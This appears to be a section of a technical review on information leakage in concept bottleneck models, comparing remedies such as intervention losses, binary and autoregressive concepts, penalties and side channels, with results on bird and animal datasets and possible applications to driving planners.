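Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but denies that it always does. He expects most real concept lists to be incomplete, because labelling is expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. An animal classifier without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it detects fur and stripes. The missing information is I(Y; X | C), or 0.5 bits in the single-concept pedestrian example. A representation of the true concepts alone can't supply it, so an accurate model must get it some other way.

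Under one definition, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The definition divides each concept's representation Ĉ_i into a part C̄_i, which an intervention changes, and a remainder R_i, which it does not change. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain the information about the answer that the true concepts lack.
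- Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). The part that an intervention changes adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

In the pedestrian example, suppose the remainder contains the right plan, "brake" or "drive on". It supplies the missing 0.5 bits, so sufficiency holds. But the concept part adds nothing, whereas the true concept carries 0.311 bits, so localization fails, and correcting "pedestrian present" might not change the plan.

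Suppose the remainder contains a cue, "movement towards the road", that is active in half of all scenes, whether or not a pedestrian is present. The planner should brake only when a pedestrian is present and the cue is active. Sufficiency still holds, and the concept part now adds 0.5 bits. This is more than 0.311, so the second condition, taken literally, fails again, even though most designers would want this arrangement. Localization therefore works better as a minimum than as an equality.

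The conditions apply only to the representation, so a predictor's output could still be unaffected by a well-localized concept. They also do not rule out the harmful partial corrections that Verghese and colleagues found.

### A loss that supplies the true concepts

To make the predictor use the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the usual task and concept losses:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

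Here g(x | C := c) is the representation with every concept set to its true value and the remainders still computed from the image, and E is the average over the training data. The predictor must give the right answer from this representation, so a second copy of the concepts in the remainders does little to reduce the loss. The encoder can reduce it by using the remainders to store information the concepts lack. The weight λ_int sets how much this term counts, and independent training is the limit as λ_int grows.

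He proves that minimising L_int maximises I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires, but the proof assumes that interventions are already localized. He hypothesizes that they become localized because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. It should be simpler for the predictor to use a concept where the intervention puts it than for the encoder to store a copy elsewhere.

An experiment supports this. He took an ordinary network with no concept loss, assigned 22 of its neurons to 22 bird concepts, and trained it with L_int. The neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, although no part of the loss compared them with the concept labels. Guessing would give 50%, and models trained on those labels reach roughly 94%.

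### The test with 22 concepts and 500 free units

The main test uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga compared a strict, independently trained CBM with a hybrid whose concept layer also had 500 unlabelled units, and trained the hybrid with an L_int weight of 5.

The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for the strict model. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid also gained more from corrected concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected.

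Both models compute the species from a weighted sum of their inputs, so for each species he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two strict models from different training runs shared 4.45. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the strict model. He concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses concepts much as the strict model does, and questions why it should be called less interpretable.

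These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence, because a top-five list leaves out the combined effect of many small weights. If 500 free units each had a value of 1 and a weight of 0.02, they would contribute 10 to the sum, five times as much as one concept with a value of 1 and a weight of 2. The two models' accuracies also differ by almost 26 percentage points, so they must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs. Models with similar lists of important concepts may therefore reach a particular answer in different ways.

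The size of the gain needs care too. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also reduced the bird data to 22 concepts and found that a linear classifier with the true values reached 84.91%. A model limited to binary predictions of the same concepts reached only 47.87%. Most of the strict model's errors thus seem to come from wrong concept predictions, rather than from concepts missing from the list. The free units may largely act as a backup for concepts that the model predicts badly. (The bird labels exaggerate the difference, because they are the same for every photograph of a species and may include attributes that a photograph doesn't show.)

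Their animal task is stronger evidence for incompleteness. With only 9 of 85 concepts, the true values gave 76.20% accuracy, while a model with free units reached 91.77% from its own predictions. Much of that model's success must have come from information outside those 9 concepts.

### Whose answer do the concepts explain?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions, so it is unfair to hold incomplete explanations against leaky models only. This seems to be a confusion between the true answer and the model's prediction. In a strict model with binary concepts, the concepts fully determine which species the model predicts, even though they may not determine the true species. Anyone with the concept values and the predictor can reproduce the model's prediction, even when it is wrong.

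An investigator wants to know why the car made its plan. If a strict planner failed to brake because its concepts didn't include "will step out", the investigator could trace the mistake to that omission. A leaky planner could make different plans from the same concept values, so those values may only partially explain a particular plan. A partial explanation cannot rule out other causes, but Espinosa Zarlenga is right that it can still be useful, especially if the alternative is a much less accurate model.

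He also sets shortcuts aside as a legitimate concern, but one that affects neural networks generally and belongs to robustness research. Removing leakage would indeed not remove all shortcuts. But his definition of benign leakage does not exclude them, because sufficiency counts any information that helps to predict the answer in the data. If "this crossing" predicts braking in recorded drives, L_int encourages the encoder to store it, just as it does brake lights. Leakage can therefore be benign by his definition and still make the car drive badly after the roadworks have ended.

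### Restricting what a concept can carry

Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes the information in their exact values, but it also lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to incomplete concept lists and part to limited concept predictors. One of their remedies is an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts concepts in order, using earlier ones as inputs for later ones. It can represent which concepts occur together, and correcting one concept also updates those that follow. On bird photographs and hospital records, this closed the accuracy gap with soft models without making interventions less effective.

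*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) later reported 76.1% for an autoregressive model on the full bird task, compared with 65.0% for a jointly trained binary model and 70.8% for its soft equivalent. But better binary predictions can't replace missing concepts. The autoregressive model that Almudévar and colleagues tested was still wrong most of the time on their artificial images, where the concepts gave little information about the task.

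Rounding also hides uncertainty, which a driver would want to take into account. Lockhart and colleagues propose running the concept network several times with random parts switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the votes. They tested this method on artificial data in which points with an unclear concept all belonged to one class. Accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary rounding to 95.2%. When the concept was clear but irrelevant to the task, accuracy stayed near 50%, as it should. They regard the averaged votes as expressing uncertainty without leakage, but the votes contain information that the concept's true value doesn't, which counts as leakage under the definition used for CBMs. The advantage is that a display could show the votes.

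Independent training doesn't reward the encoder for leaking information, but it can reduce accuracy considerably. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) tested an independently trained model on 15 bird species. The model reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the paper's own jointly trained model and 91.3% for a network without a concept layer.

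### Penalties on extra information

Penalties leave the concepts as continuous numbers but discourage the encoder from adding extra information to them. In 2025, Almudévar and colleagues proposed a penalty that gives every concept value a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target. In the example, the values for both kinds of pedestrian would move towards 3, and the difference that the planner relied on would shrink.

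The penalty reduces leakage, but how much it lowers accuracy depends on the concept list. When the model had to name the shape of objects in images, a strong penalty removed all measurable information about a task-relevant property missing from the list, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On the bird data, where the concepts describe the species better, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%, but over half of the measured leakage remained.

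On another set of artificial images, the representation initially removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the missing properties. A weaker penalty cut this to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy dropped to 32.2% only when the figure fell to 0.2%. A predictor can evidently do very well with a small amount of leaked information, so a large reduction in measured leakage does not guarantee that the predictor reaches its answer differently.

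Galliamov and colleagues report almost no such loss of accuracy. In a soft, jointly trained CBM, their penalty raised accuracy on the bird data from 70.8% to 72.7% and cut an impurity score, which measures how much the concepts reveal about one another, from 4.69 to 2.01. Results on the animal data were mixed, with small losses in several models.

Almudévar and colleagues penalise whatever the true concept doesn't explain, whereas Galliamov and colleagues penalise information about the image but reward information about the answer, so useful leakage can survive. In the pedestrian example, the difference between 0.95 and 0.75 adds 0.5 bits to both kinds of information. Galliamov and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.5, so these two terms together still favour keeping the leak.

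It is also unclear why their penalty helps. They found that penalised CBMs retained more information about the image than ordinary ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The improvement may come from better training in general rather than a tighter bottleneck.

Moreau and colleagues train with a loss that penalises task leakage. It is the squared difference between how much information the learned concepts carry about the answer and how much the true concepts carry. They estimate these amounts with smooth curves so that training can reduce the difference. On news articles with photographs, the loss cut task leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell. But the task had 195 concepts for only four categories, so the model probably needed little information beyond the concepts. The loss also measures one concept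 at a time and uses nearly the same formula as the score used to evaluate it, so both could miss information spread across several concepts.

Adding concepts may reduce leakage more than any penalty. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the bird concepts, the impurity score of the soft CBM rose from 4.69 to 16.29. With the penalty, it was still 13.26. For a driving network, this is a reason to label brake lights, indicators and traffic lights before trying to suppress other information in the queries.

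### A separate channel for the rest

Another approach passes the extra information through a side channel, separate from the concepts. Havasi and colleagues tested one alongside their autoregressive model. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) caution that an unconstrained side channel improves performance but causes leakage, and they propose ways to reduce it.

The predictor may also depend on the channel so much that correcting concepts has little effect. Marcou and colleagues found this in their residual stochastic model when it had 500 free units and no L_int. Its accuracy hardly changed as they corrected more concepts. Adding L_int restored the response, and with only 20 free units the model responded even without it.

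Their model also addresses a weakness of the hybrid CBM, in which the free units stay the same after a correction even if they contradict it. It predicts a joint normal distribution over the concepts and the free units, including how they vary together. When someone corrects the concepts to z_c, the expected values of the free units change from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the vector of the concepts' predicted values, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts, and Σ_rc is the covariance between the free units and the concepts. If a concept has a predicted value of 1, a variance of 4, and a covariance of 2 with a free unit, correcting the concept to 3 raises the free unit by (2/4) × (3 − 1) = 1.

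If pedestrians near the kerb usually also show hidden signs that they are about to step out, moving a pedestrian back from the kerb in a driving network would automatically weaken those signs. A researcher who wants to test the effect of her position alone would have to turn this updating off.

On the bird task with 22 concepts, the model reached 68.20%, compared with 49.03% for a similar model without free units. It exceeded 90% when all concepts were corrected. The main comparisons don't include an otherwise identical model whose free units stay fixed after a correction, so they don't show how much the updating contributes. Marcou and colleagues note that the model may learn only weak links between concepts and free units, and that the number of links grows with the square of the number of variables.

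Using a free channel only during training does not reliably prevent leakage. Moreau and colleagues tested an existing method that removes the channel after training. On the news data, the method's task leakage score was 0.377, compared with 0.005 for their own model, and its accuracy fell when they corrected its concepts.

### Driving versions of the remedies

The studies of these remedies used photographs, text, hospital records and artificial data. In the table, "untested" means none of these studies tested the design in a driving network.

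| Remedy | Possible driving version | Main risk | Driving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary concepts | Round positions and headings before a learned planner receives them | Loss of small but important differences | Untested; Look gave unrounded outputs to hand-written planners |
| Autoregressive concepts | Decode position, then heading, then forecast, each from the earlier results | Early mistakes spread | Untested |
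| Averaged votes | Show and pass on how many of ten detector runs found a pedestrian | Ten runs per frame | Untested |
| Independent training | Train the planner on annotated boxes, then run it on detected ones | Planner unprepared for detection errors | Untested as a remedy; some planners do learn from object lists |
| Training with true concepts supplied | Replace detected boxes with true ones at random during training | Too much trust in wrong boxes | Untested |
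| Information-bottleneck penalty | Penalise whatever a query contains that its true box cannot predict | Loss of brake lights and signs of uncertainty | Untested |
| Leakage loss | Penalise an object's representation for predicting the human plan better than its true box does | Leakage spread over several objects | Untested |
| Separate channel | Send unlabelled information through a vector that engineers can switch off | Hidden shortcuts | Untested |

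Substituting true boxes is difficult in UniAD because a box does not determine a query. A designer could reserve seven numbers in each query for the box and leave the rest free. During training, the designer would overwrite the reserved numbers with the true box for a random quarter of the objects, the usual rate for corrections in concept embedding models. For objects the network missed, the designer would also have to supply the free numbers, perhaps from a typical query.

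Alternatively, the network could compute each training plan twice, once with detected boxes and once with all the true ones, and learn from the errors in both. This is closer to L_int, which Espinosa Zarlenga notes did not reduce accuracy in hybrid models with many free units, whereas random substitution had. However, true boxes are not available on the road, and a planner that has learned to trust boxes might follow a misplaced one even when other information reveals the mistake. Hu and colleagues hoped to reduce this kind of error by passing queries along.

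To make the channel switchable, engineers could turn it off at random during training so that the planner learns to drive both with and without it. Otherwise, a change of plan after the channel is turned off might only show that the input was unfamiliar. Espinosa Zarlenga did something similar on a scene-recognition task with 717 categories and about 20 pictures of each, disabling 75% of the free units at random to stop them from memorising the training pictures. In UniAD, the switch would also have to cover the BEV features, because the same information could still reach the planner through them.

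### Unlabelled cues on the road

Some unlabelled information could prevent a crash. Suppose the car in front brakes, and the planner needs half a second longer to detect this from the car's box than from its brake lights. At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 7.5 m in that time. UniAD's planner also attended to two cars that its tracker had missed, and a planner limited to the tracker's boxes would have received no information about them. It would be hard to justify removing such information only to make the display a complete explanation.

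But if a free channel is trained to supply whatever the boxes lack, and most of the recordings are uneventful, it would probably learn a good deal about the car's current motion and about places where drivers usually slow down. Giving the planner the car's speed as a labelled input would reduce the first problem but not the second. Testing on similar recordings would not reveal either problem, because both shortcuts would improve the score.

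This favours keeping the extra information, but in a separate channel and with as many useful concepts labelled as possible. The car could then compute two plans at the crossing, one with the channel on and one with it off. If it planned 3 m/s with the channel on and 8 m/s with it off, an investigator would know that the displayed pedestrian did not explain the low speed, but not whether the channel had supplied a brake light or a memory of old roadworks. To find out, engineers would have to test scenes where following the suspected cue would be wrong, such as the same crossing without the roadworks.

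They could also limit what the channel may do, for example by having the car always drive at the lower of the two planned speeds. Unlabelled information could then make the car slow down, but not drive faster than it would on the labelled information alone. None of the studies above tested such a rule, and it would not cover steering. A shortcut could also still cause harm by making the car brake in front of another vehicle for no visible reason.
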